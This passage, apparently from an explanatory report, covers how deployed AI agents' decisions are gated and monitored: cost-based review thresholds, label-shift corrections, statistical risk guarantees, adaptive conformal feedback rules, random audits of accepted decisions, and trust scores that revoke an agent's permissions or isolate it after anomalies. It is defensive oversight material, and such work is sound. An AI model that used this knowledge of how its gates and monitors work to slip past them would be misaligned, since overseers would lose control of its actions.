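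For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the formula can give a threshold too high to verify in practice. If an error costs $50,000 and a review costs $5, the threshold is 0.9999. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 10,000 decisions above some score is wrong, a developer would need about 30,000 labelled cases above that score with no errors. It is usually simpler to require a review of every such action, whatever its score.

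### Changes in the mix of cases

Now suppose the costs stay the same but the cases get harder, and the share of the agent's decisions that are right falls from 92.5% to 75%. If the score is calibrated for the new cases, more of them will fall below the threshold, but the threshold should not move, because it depends only on costs. A decision scored 0.90 is still wrong one time in ten, so acting on it still costs $5 on average, the same as a review.

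A score calibrated on the old cases is another matter. Assume that scores are distributed as before among right decisions, and as before among wrong ones, so that only the proportions of right and wrong have changed. Statisticians call this prior probability shift or label shift. Bayes' theorem then gives the correction. If b is the old share of right decisions and b′ the new one,

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)],

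where the odds are p / (1 − p). Elkan proved an equivalent formula, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a similar one for diseases that become more or less common. On the scale of log odds, the correction is the same for every case.

For the refund agent, the odds of a right decision fall from 12.3 to 3, so the correction multiplies all odds by 0.243. An old score of 0.95 has odds of 19, which become 4.6, or a probability of 0.82. To reach a true probability of 0.90, a case needs an old score of about 0.974, or odds of 37.

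| Old score | Decisions before | Decisions after | Wrong after | True probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 418 | 17 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 281 | 50 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 197 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 104 | 83 | 0.20 |

If the shop keeps the old scores and the old cutoff of 0.90, it accepts the two upper groups and pays about $4,840 per 1,000 decisions, almost as much as reviewing everything. It can reduce this to about $3,740 by accepting only the top group, either by keeping the old scores and raising the cutoff to 0.974 or by correcting the scores and keeping the cutoff at 0.90. Doing both would send all 1,000 decisions to reviewers, at a cost of $5,000, because the top group's corrected score of 0.96 is below 0.974.

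Correcting the scores is usually better when the costs also vary, because the same correction works for every threshold. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) takes this approach. Its abstention method uses only calibrated probabilities, so it needs no changes once they are calibrated to the new case mix.

The shop also has to find out the new share of right decisions. It can check a random sample of recent cases, including ones that the gate accepted. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that needs no new labels:

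1. Start with the old share of right decisions.
2. Correct all the recent scores for the current estimate of the share.
3. Take the average corrected score as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

For the refund agent, the estimates start at 0.89, 0.86 and 0.83 and settle at 0.75. The first is the average old score, which is far too high. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that this is why the method recalibrates before it averages. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method needs scores that were well calibrated on the old cases.

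The correction can also do harm. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes prior probability shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the probability of each outcome, given the details of the case, stays the same. If the shop receives more unreadable receipts, the agent is right less often, but a score of 0.95 may still mean a 95% chance of being right. Lowering that score to 0.82 would then waste reviewers' time. The shop can check for this with a labelled random sample. If the average score matches the share of right decisions, there is no sign that the scores need correcting. If the average is 0.89 and the share is 0.75, the scores need correcting. Even then, the assumption behind the formula may be false, for example when fraudsters learn to imitate genuine claims and wrong decisions start to score higher. The shop should then recalibrate on fresh labels. If labels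 keep arriving, it can also use them to adjust the threshold directly.

### Limited reviewers' time

The cost rule assumes the shop can buy as many reviews as it wants for $5 each. With the two levels of stakes, the rule sends 230 of every 1,000 decisions to review. If the reviewers have time for only 100, the shop should choose the cases with the highest expected loss, (1 − p)w.

| Error cost and score | Cases | Expected loss per case | Reviews needed so far |
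|---|---|---|---|
| $400, 0.50 | 5 | $200 | 5 |
| $400, 0.80 | 15 | $80 | 20 |
| $50, 0.50 | 45 | $25 | 65 |
| $400, 0.95 | 30 | $20 | 95 |
| $50, 0.80 | 135 | $10 | 230 |
| $400, 0.99 | 50 | $4 | 280 |
| $50, 0.95 | 270 | $2.50 | 550 |
| $50, 0.99 | 450 | $0.50 | 1,000 |

Reviewing from the top of this list and carrying out the rest costs $2,900. Reviewing the least confident decisions first, whatever their stakes, costs $3,900, because 30 costly cases at 0.95 confidence go through unreviewed while reviewers check ordinary ones at 0.80. The worst choice is to flag all 230 cases and let reviewers pick 100 at random, which costs about $4,580. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) likewise criticises fraud detectors for flagging more cases than staff can check, which leaves staff acting on a random subset.

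*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves the general result behind this ranking. Accepting cases in order of expected loss, lowest first, is optimal for three goals, with only the cutoff differing: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage within a limit on selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. If reviewers make mistakes, a review prevents an expected loss of (1 − p − e)w, so the shop should rank by that amount.

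A shortage of reviewers therefore works like a higher price for reviews. With 100 reviews available, the last case reviewed has an expected loss of $10, so the shop should set its thresholds as if a review cost $10, which means 0.80 for ordinary cases and 0.975 for costly ones. The 135 ordinary cases at 0.80 are tied, so the shop can fill the remaining five places with any of them. The $10 figure also helps with staffing, because each extra review, up to the 230th, costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $10.

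With several reviewers, deciding who handles each case becomes an assignment problem. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) argues that a rule applied to one case at a time can't respect the limits on each person's workload. It instead assigns a whole batch at once, giving each case to either the model or one expert, to maximise the expected number of correct decisions. This could, for example, keep a specialist in foreign receipts from spending the day on cases anyone could handle.

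Many systems can't wait for a batch and have to rank each case against recent ones or adjust a threshold as the queue grows. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments with a limited number of analysts, compared two policies of this kind. One used a probability threshold. The other flagged the highest-scoring share k of payments from the current and previous hour, where

k = k₀ / (1 + 0.25 Q/N),

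k₀ is the share flagged at the usual workload, and Q/N is the number of queued alerts per analyst. Four queued alerts per analyst thus reduce the base share by half. When the fraud score was good, the probability threshold did better on average in every scenario. At half the normal staffing, the simulator's measure of losses was 0.314 with the probability threshold and 0.399 with the ranking. The ranking flags about the same share in quiet and busy hours alike, even if one hour contains much more fraud, and more of its alerts expired before an analyst reached them. It did better only when the scores saturated, which made the probability threshold useless. A system whose scores bunch together at one end of the scale may therefore be better off with a ranking until someone recalibrates it.

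### Guaranteeing a maximum selective risk

Sometimes nobody can put a price on an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) mention this difficulty in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, with the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The developer can instead limit selective risk, the error rate among accepted decisions, but the limit still implies a price for an error. If the shop allows at most 2.5% of accepted decisions to be wrong, it accepts the groups at 0.99 and 0.95. With reviews at $5, that choice is right only if an error costs between $25 and $100.

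A risk limit and the cost rule can give different answers when the mix of cases changes. After the shift to 75% right decisions, 4% of the decisions in the top group are wrong. With a risk limit of 2.5%, the shop would have to review every decision, for $5,000. Under the cost rule, it would still accept the top group, for a total of $3,740.

A gate that meets the limit on a labelled sample may not meet it on future cases. Sample errors vary by chance, and a developer who picks the lowest threshold that looks acceptable tends to pick one that did well by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured this with language models that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. The goal was to agree with people at least 90% of the time, and each method ran on 1,000 random splits of the data.

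| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.90 as if confidence were calibrated | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the goal on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in turn, thresholds chosen by a statistical test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The statistical test used 500 labelled cases and aimed for a 90% chance of meeting the goal. Its coverage was only two percentage points below that of the method that failed more than half the time. The gap was this small partly because the test was paired with a better confidence score.

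Such tests use an upper bound on the true error rate. If k of the n accepted cases in the sample are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. For 20 errors in 800 accepted refunds and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3.6%, compared with an observed rate of 2.5%.

Trying several thresholds gives chance more opportunities to mislead, so the developer has to allow for that too. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does it as follows:

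1. Label a random sample of m cases and sort them by confidence.
2. Set a trial threshold in the middle of the list, count the errors above it and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the range. This takes about log₂ m steps, and each bound uses δ divided by the number of steps.

With 1,000 labelled refunds there are ten steps, and the bound at a threshold of 0.90 rises to 4.3%. A shop that wants at most 3% wrong decisions would have to raise its threshold to 0.97, where the bound is 2.8%, and its coverage would fall from 80% to 50%. With 20,000 labelled decisions in the same proportions, the bound at 0.90 would be 2.9%, and the shop could keep that threshold. Much of the coverage lost to a guarantee is therefore due to having too few labels.

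Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001. With a limit of 1%, the gate accepted 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of them. With a limit of 5%, it accepted 96% and was wrong on 4.9%.

Jung and colleagues avoid dividing δ among the thresholds by testing them in order, starting with the strictest and stopping before the bound on the error rate exceeds the target. The strictest threshold must therefore accept enough cases to pass the test. For example, showing an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence takes at least 22 accepted cases, even if all of them are correct.

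Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gives a weaker guarantee with a simpler calculation. It suits any loss that can only fall as the threshold rises, such as the share of all decisions that are both accepted and wrong. The developer adds one imaginary error to the sample and chooses the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

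where α is the limit. With 1,000 labelled refunds and a limit of 2.5% of all decisions, the threshold of 0.90 passes, at 21/1,001, and 0.75 fails, at 51/1,001. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. One particular sample may still lead to a threshold that exceeds the limit.

Selective risk doesn't fit this method, because raising the threshold can lower the risk by excluding a wrong decision or raise it by excluding a right one. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for such losses the method can miss its limit by almost any amount. Angelopoulos (2026) later proved, in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, that the guarantee holds with a correction that depends on how much the threshold changes when one case is removed from the sample. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labelled cases and a target accuracy of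 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. A test with a high-probability guarantee, like those described above, accepted fewer cases.

The correction in that experiment was an estimate, with no proof that it is large enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows with an exact counterexample that a related method, which picks the most permissive threshold that looks safe on the sample, can break the limit on average. The paper's remedy starts from a stricter threshold that a separate sample has shown to be safe, and relaxes it only a little. For example, if the safe threshold accepts half of all cases with an error rate of 3%, the limit is 5% and there are 1,000 labelled cases, the formula allows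 the search to go at most seven cases beyond the safe threshold. For most developers, the binomial bound is easier to explain and check.

All these guarantees assume that the system stays the same and that future cases resemble the labelled sample. In the simplest version, both sets of cases are independent random draws from the same population. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) certifies a whole pipeline, from generating an answer to checking its proof, and requires the developer to freeze the pipeline and the list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. A model update or a change in the mix of cases ends the guarantee. After the shift in the refund example, 9.5% of the decisions accepted at the old cutoff of 0.90 are wrong, more than twice the bound of 4.3%.

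### Guarantees for groups of cases

A limit that holds on average may be far exceeded for some groups of people. Suppose that 100 of the 800 refunds accepted at 0.90 are for international orders, and that 10 of these are wrong, along with 10 of the other 700. Selective risk is then 2.5% overall but 10% for international orders. The overall figure also depends on the mix of orders. If international orders rise to half of the accepted refunds, it increases to 5.7%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind of order.

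A gate can widen such differences. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode" because average accuracy usually improves, so the gate seems to be working. It found that gates can still work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before it abstains on any cases.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single threshold on multiple-choice questions with an error limit of 10%. When the mix of groups differed moderately between the test and calibration samples, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They then divided the questions into a hierarchy of groups by domain and difficulty, calibrated a separate threshold for each group, and used a stricter bound to allow for the number of groups.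 A question rejected by its own group's threshold could still pass the threshold of a broader group, which was calibrated on the questions left over. On the ARC Challenge science questions, the hierarchical method produced no violations in 500 trials for two of the three models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Separate thresholds need many more labels. A group with no errors still needs 44 accepted cases to show an error rate below 10% with 99% confidence, and 119 to show one below 2.5% with 95% confidence. The shop's 100 international refunds would be too few for the second requirement even if all were right. Separate thresholds also reduced coverage. The two successful models answered a share of questions 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question, while Llama-3.1-8B still slightly exceeded the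 limit in its worst group.

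## Updating the threshold as conditions drift

The one-off correction for a changed case mix, like the change that cut the refund agent's accuracy from 92.5% to 75%, works if someone notices the change and the mix then stays the same. But new products, new fraud tactics and model updates may keep changing the mix. A feedback rule instead adjusts the threshold after every decision, raising it if the gate accepted a wrong decision and lowering it slightly otherwise.

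A fixed threshold can start to flag more harmless cases than intended while the score still ranks cases almost perfectly. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware classifier on three months of files, fixed its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and tested it on each later month. The AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but in two months the classifier flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19%, apart from one month at 0.34%. Retraining changes the model as well as the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show how much updating the threshold alone would have helped.

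Sometimes no threshold helps. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a statistical test to set thresholds for language models that choose among fixed options, then changed the tasks. With an error limit of 10% and the probability of the model's top option as the score, the small model Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests. A score trained on several signs of uncertainty reduced this to 5. But on two of the new tasks, sorting bank customers' messages and financial news, even the most confident 5% of the model's decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. On those tasks, a feedback rule could meet the limit only by rejecting nearly everything.

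### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-known feedback rule comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It applies to prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of answers meant to contain the true one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. A wider set misses less often but is less informative. At each step t, the system issues a set built for a nominal miss rate α_t, observes the outcome and updates

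α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next set. A hit raises α_t a little.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T steps the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ),

whatever the data. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses above target equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ, so the proof only has to show that α_t stays within narrow limits. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, which pushes α_t back up. Above 1, the set is empty and must miss, which pushes it down. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. It is therefore a promise about the long run.

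In a test on forecasts of daily stock volatility, the adaptive rule did well on all 12 stocks, while a fixed level clearly failed on some. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed level missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

### A feedback rule for a gate

A gate has no set to widen, so the rule has to move the threshold and count a different kind of error. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to any setting that makes a system's decisions more or less cautious. For a gate with threshold τ, it becomes

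τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(ℓ_t − ε),

where ε is the target and ℓ_t is 1 if the gate accepted a wrong decision. If the decision was right, or the gate sent it to a reviewer, ℓ_t is 0.

Suppose the shop sets a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02. Each accepted error raises the threshold by 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.019, and every other decision lowers it by 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. Ten updates during a bad spell might go as follows.

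| Decision | Threshold | Score | Result | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.95 | Accepted, right | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.99 | Accepted, right | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.95 | Accepted, wrong | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.80 | Reviewed | 0.916 |
| 5 | 0.916 | 0.95 | Accepted, wrong | 0.935 |
| 6 | 0.935 | 0.99 | Accepted, right | 0.934 |
| 7 | 0.934 | 0.95 | Accepted, wrong | 0.953 |
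| 8 | 0.953 | 0.95 | Reviewed | 0.952 |
| 9 | 0.952 | 0.99 | Accepted, right | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.95 | Reviewed | 0.950 |

The threshold always equals its starting value plus γ times the excess errors, meaning errors made minus errors the target allows. After the third error, the gate stops accepting decisions scored 0.95. By the eleventh decision, the threshold has fallen just far enough to accept them again. The gate has by then made 3 errors where the target allowed 0.5, so with γ = 0.02 the threshold is 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 above its starting value.

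No refund scores above 0.99, so a threshold above that sends every refund to reviewers, and the gate can make no errors while it stays there. The threshold therefore can't exceed 0.99 + 0.019, or 1.009, which limits the excess to (1.009 − 0.90)/0.02, or about 5.5 errors. In the first 1,000 decisions, the gate would wrongly accept at most 55 refunds, however the cases changed. This guarantee depends on having a safe fallback, which here is reviewing every refund.

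The lower half of the original guarantee, which keeps the error rate from settling below the target, doesn't hold for a gate. An empty prediction set always misses, but a gate that accepts everything makes errors only when the agent does. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update to other losses. Their proof that the average loss converges to the target requires the loss to be above the target at one extreme and below it at the other. If the refund agent is wrong only 1% of the time, no threshold can raise the error rate to 5%, so the update keeps lowering the threshold.

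That fall is dangerous because the threshold may recover too slowly when the agent gets worse. With an error target of 2%, a step size of 0.005 and an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold would fall from 0.90 to about −1.1 after 40,000 decisions. If the agent's accuracy then dropped to 75%, the threshold would need about 1,400 decisions to climb back to 0.50, and the gate would meanwhile accept 320 errors more than the target allows. The long-run average would still be within the target, because the low error rate in the good period would offset the later errors. A floor under the threshold, say at 0.75, prevents this and keeps the upper bound on errors, since it only limits how much a good period can offset later errors.

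*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting an upper limit on the value being updated can break the guarantee, because errors made at the limit no longer change the value. Its method lets the value go past the limit and forces the safe action there. A shop that capped its threshold at 0.95 to keep some refunds automatic would lose the guarantee in the same way.

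The target also has to suit the costs. It limits the share of all decisions that are both accepted and wrong, which is lower than selective risk. In normal conditions, a 5% target would lower the threshold until the gate accepted the group at 0.80, for a total cost of $2,750 per 1,000 decisions instead of $2,000. A 2% target matches the best threshold, 0.90. After the drop in accuracy, the same 2% target would raise the threshold to about 0.95. The total cost would be about $3,820, compared with $4,840 for a fixed threshold of 0.90 and $3,740 for the best possible threshold.

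The shop could target selective risk by updating only after accepted decisions. But if errors pushed the threshold above 0.99, the gate would accept no more decisions, so no update would ever lower the threshold and automation would stop permanently.

### Step size and late outcomes

With a target of 2%, it takes 49 decisions without an accepted error to undo the effect of one error, whatever the step size. The step size determines how far the threshold moves. The table shows how the threshold moves on average after the drop in accuracy, when it has to rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

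| Step size | Rise after one error | Decisions needed to reach 0.95 | Errors above target in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,070 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 210 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 20 | 1 |

The largest step makes the threshold oscillate in normal conditions, although it looks best here. Two errors in a row, which will sometimes happen by chance, would raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.998 and stop all automation. The gate would then need 8 decisions to start accepting scores of 0.99 again, and another 40 without an error to accept scores of 0.95. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their tests, and their theory supports using larger steps when conditions change faster. Too small a step can also do harm, as in a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues where a robot crossing a busy square collided with pedestrians.

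Late outcomes delay the correction and then make it overshoot. Suppose the shop learns whether a refund was right only 200 decisions later, and uses a step of 0.005. The threshold doesn't react for the first 200 decisions after the drop in accuracy. It then climbs to 0.95 as before, but the shop is still waiting for the outcomes of another 200 decisions made while the threshold was too low. Those outcomes push it to about 0.997, and reviewers have to handle every case for about 240 decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that a guarantee of this type still holds with delays of up to D rounds, but the terms that depend on the step size grow D-fold. Here 200 × 0.005 is 1, the full range of scores, so the shop would need a smaller step.

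El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, argue that the effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how long conditions persist. If a wave of fraud lasts three days and the shop learns of wrong payments after a week, the threshold rises only after the wave has ended. Delays also cause bias when they are related to the outcome. A customer whose valid claim is refused may complain the same day, while a wrong payment may surface only in the quarterly accounts. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a guarantee for its monitoring method holds with late labels only if the lateness is unrelated to the outcomes.

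### Outcomes that nobody sees

The rule requires knowing whether each accepted decision was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) observes that methods for arbitrarily changing data typically assume that the true answer is always revealed. In the refund system, the right answer is known mostly for decisions that the gate held back, because reviewers check those and nobody checks the ones it accepted.

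After the drop in accuracy, the shop would find 183 errors among the 301 decisions it reviewed, an error rate of 61%. That rate is a poor guide to the 699 decisions it accepted, of which 9.5% are wrong. Treating every accepted decision as right unless a customer complains is worse, because the rule would count unreported wrong payments as successes and lower the threshold when it should raise it.

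The remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted decisions. The shop can audit riskier groups more often, as long as it weights each result by the inverse of the audit probability. For example, it might audit 6% of accepted decisions scored 0.99 and 20% of those scored 0.95.

| Score | Accepted | Audit probability | Audited | Errors found | Weight of each error | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
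| 0.99 | 418 | 6% | 25 | 1 | 16.7 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 281 | 20% | 56 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 699 | | 81 | 11 | | 67 |

The unweighted error rate among audited cases, 11/81 or 14%, is too high because the audits concentrate on the riskier group. The weighted estimate, 67/699 or 9.5%, is correct. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that a plain average of selectively audited outcomes can make the worse of two systems look better, however many cases the auditors check. Weighting works only if every accepted decision has some chance of being audited. If the shop never checked scores of 0.99, weighting could not account for the 17 errors there.

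At $5 each, the 81 audits cost $405 per 1,000 decisions. The best threshold after the drop saves $1,100 compared with the old one, so the audits save more than they cost if they lead the shop to that threshold. When conditions are stable, the audits add expense without saving anything.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build this weighting into the feedback rule. When the system sees an outcome, it divides the correction by the probability of seeing that outcome. Otherwise, it makes no correction. On average, the updates are the same as if the system saw every outcome. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee as holding over the random draw of observed outcomes, so an unlucky series of audits can still mislead the system.

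The weights make each update larger and more erratic. With a step of 0.005, one error found among the refunds scored 0.99 would raise the threshold by about 0.08, from 0.90 to 0.98. When Zhao and colleagues forecast stock prices with only 10% of the true prices revealed, the largest step produced very wide ranges, while smaller steps kept coverage near the 90% target with much narrower ranges. The shop would have to use a smaller step, and so adapt more slowly, or collect a week of audits before each update. It could also divide by the sum of the weights actually drawn, which *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) does to reduce variance, though this adds a slight bias.

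Some warning signs are visible before outcomes are known. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends monitoring how often the threshold raises an alert. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model made each choice, in recent windows of 50, with the usual frequencies. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of correct answers that monitoring the model's confidence missed. For the refund agent, a sudden rise in the share of proposals to pay could trigger extra audits before anyone knows whether those payments are wrong.

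### Updated thresholds for language models

Chat systems have the opposite gap, because users can rate the answers they receive but nobody learns whether a withheld answer was right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this case. It picks at random among 1,000 candidate thresholds, favouring those that have avoided errors without abstaining too often. Each rating gives information about many thresholds at once. For example, a wrong answer scored 0.80 would have passed every threshold up to 0.80.

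In one experiment, GPT-5.4 answered 15,000 questions about a changing series of text passages, and a smaller model rated the answers. The target for selective risk was 10%. Selective risk fell to about 11% with the updated threshold, compared with about 19% when the threshold stayed at zero. A threshold of zero accepts every answer, so the difference reflects the benefit of filtering answers as well as the benefit of updating the threshold. Comparing the updated threshold with a well-chosen fixed one would have been a harder test.

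An updated threshold, like a fixed one, can meet its target on average while errors cluster in one group. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, in streams of 60,000. GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a random 20% of the questions were hard, within the 10% target, but 13.8% when 80% were hard. Across the mixtures, the error rate was about 16% to 21% on the hard questions and 5% to 7% on the easy ones. If the shop's $400 refunds were also its hard ones, the feedback rule would permit errors on them as long as low error rates on cheap, easy refunds kept the average on target. A separate threshold and target for costly refunds would prevent this, but with a tenth of the cases, that threshold would take about ten times as long to adapt.

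Another approach makes the updates depend directly on losses. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) study decisions such as whether a factory should cut its electricity use before a possible price spike. Their method keeps the long-run miss rate at its target, as adaptive conformal inference does, but at each step it chooses among candidate prediction sets by the estimated loss from the action each would lead to. On all four time series they tested, it had a lower average loss than acting on either the predicted probabilities alone or ordinary adaptive prediction sets.

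## Turning an agent's record into a trust score

The feedback rule sets one threshold for everything an agent does. A shop that uses several agents, or lets one agent do several kinds of work, also has to decide what each agent may do. It can base these permissions on each agent's trust score. Each decision an agent is permitted to make must still pass the confidence gate.

### From outcomes to a score

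*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a simple score for traders in online markets. The score is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given an agent's past successes and failures. The system keeps two counts, a and b, which both start at 1. Each success adds 1 to a, each failure adds 1 to b, and the score is a/(a + b). An agent with no record scores 0.5. After seven successes and one failure, it scores 8/10, or 0.80.

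This version assumes that the success rate never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Suppose the refund agent has been right 9,250 times in 10,000 when its accuracy drops to 75%. After another 1,000 decisions, its score is still 0.91. Jøsang and Ismail therefore added a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, which shrinks the old counts whenever a new outcome arrives. Many later systems also give failures a weight ω above 1, so that trust falls faster than it rises. In the form used by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, the update is

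a ← γa + 1 and b ← γb after a success,

a ← γa and b ← γb + ω after a failure.

With their values, γ = 0.985 and ω = 3, an outcome loses half its influence after 46 further checks.

As with the feedback rule, the outcomes should come from random audits and not just from the decisions that the gate held back.

### What a weighted score means

Suppose the agent is right with probability ρ. Each check then adds ρ to a and ω(1 − ρ) to b on average, while forgetting removes a share 1 − γ of each count. The gains and losses balance when a = ρ/(1 − γ) and b = ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels in a/(a + b), so in the long run

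trust = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With a failure weight of 3, an agent that is right 90% of the time ends up with a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The forgetting factor affects only how quickly the score gets there and how much it fluctuates.

| True reliability | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
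| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

A weighted score is therefore not a probability of being right. With a weight of 3, a trust threshold of 0.90 admits only agents that are right at least 96.4% of the time. A developer who wants agents that are right nine times in ten should set the threshold at 0.75. Applying the cost rule directly to a weighted score would count the harm of errors twice, because the rule already raises the threshold when errors are more harmful. The developer should first convert the score T back into a reliability, ωT/(1 + (ω − 1)T).

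In other update rules, a much larger weight can be hard to see. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that controls what language-model agents may do, starts each agent with a score of 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomalous one cuts the score by 30%. Three anomalies in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write data after the second and goes into an isolated environment after the third. Recovering from a single anomaly, from 0.560 back to 0.8, takes 79 normal outcomes.

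Under this rule, the average score settles at the value given by the same formula with a weight of 0.30/0.01, or 30. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of an honest agent's actions, the agent's score averages about 0.39, low enough to lose write access. *AGENTCAP* reports 23 configurations in which it took between 1 and 10 anomalies to isolate an agent and a legitimate request always went through. But each trial included only one such request, so the test can't show how months of occasional false alarms would affect an honest agent.

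### Short, old and unrelated records

Nine right decisions out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the second record is much better evidence. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, handle this with the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. If a share p of n outcomes is right, the bound is

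[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Record | Share right | Beta score, weight 1 | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

An agent with no errors needs 35 checked outcomes for its bound to reach 0.90. The refund agent, which is right 92.5% of the time, needs about 550. The bound must be calculated from the actual counts, before failures are given any extra weight.

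Records also go out of date when an agent is idle. Jlassi and colleagues move each score towards a neutral 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days, so a score of 0.90 becomes 0.70 after one month and 0.60 after two. The same rule raises low scores, so an agent at 0.20 rises to 0.46 after 90 idle days. A system that uses this decay should therefore not restore a permission until the agent has passed new checks.

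An agent's record in one kind of work is weak evidence of how well it will do another. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, describes trust as a relation with three parts: "Alice trusts Bob to do X". Jlassi and colleagues keep a separate score for each domain, so an agent with an excellent record in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. Each score then rests on fewer checked outcomes, which is also a drawback of setting separate thresholds for groups of cases.

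### A threshold for each permission

If the shop has to allow or forbid a whole class of actions, the cost rule gives the reliability each class requires. The table assumes a review costs $5 and failures have a weight of 3.

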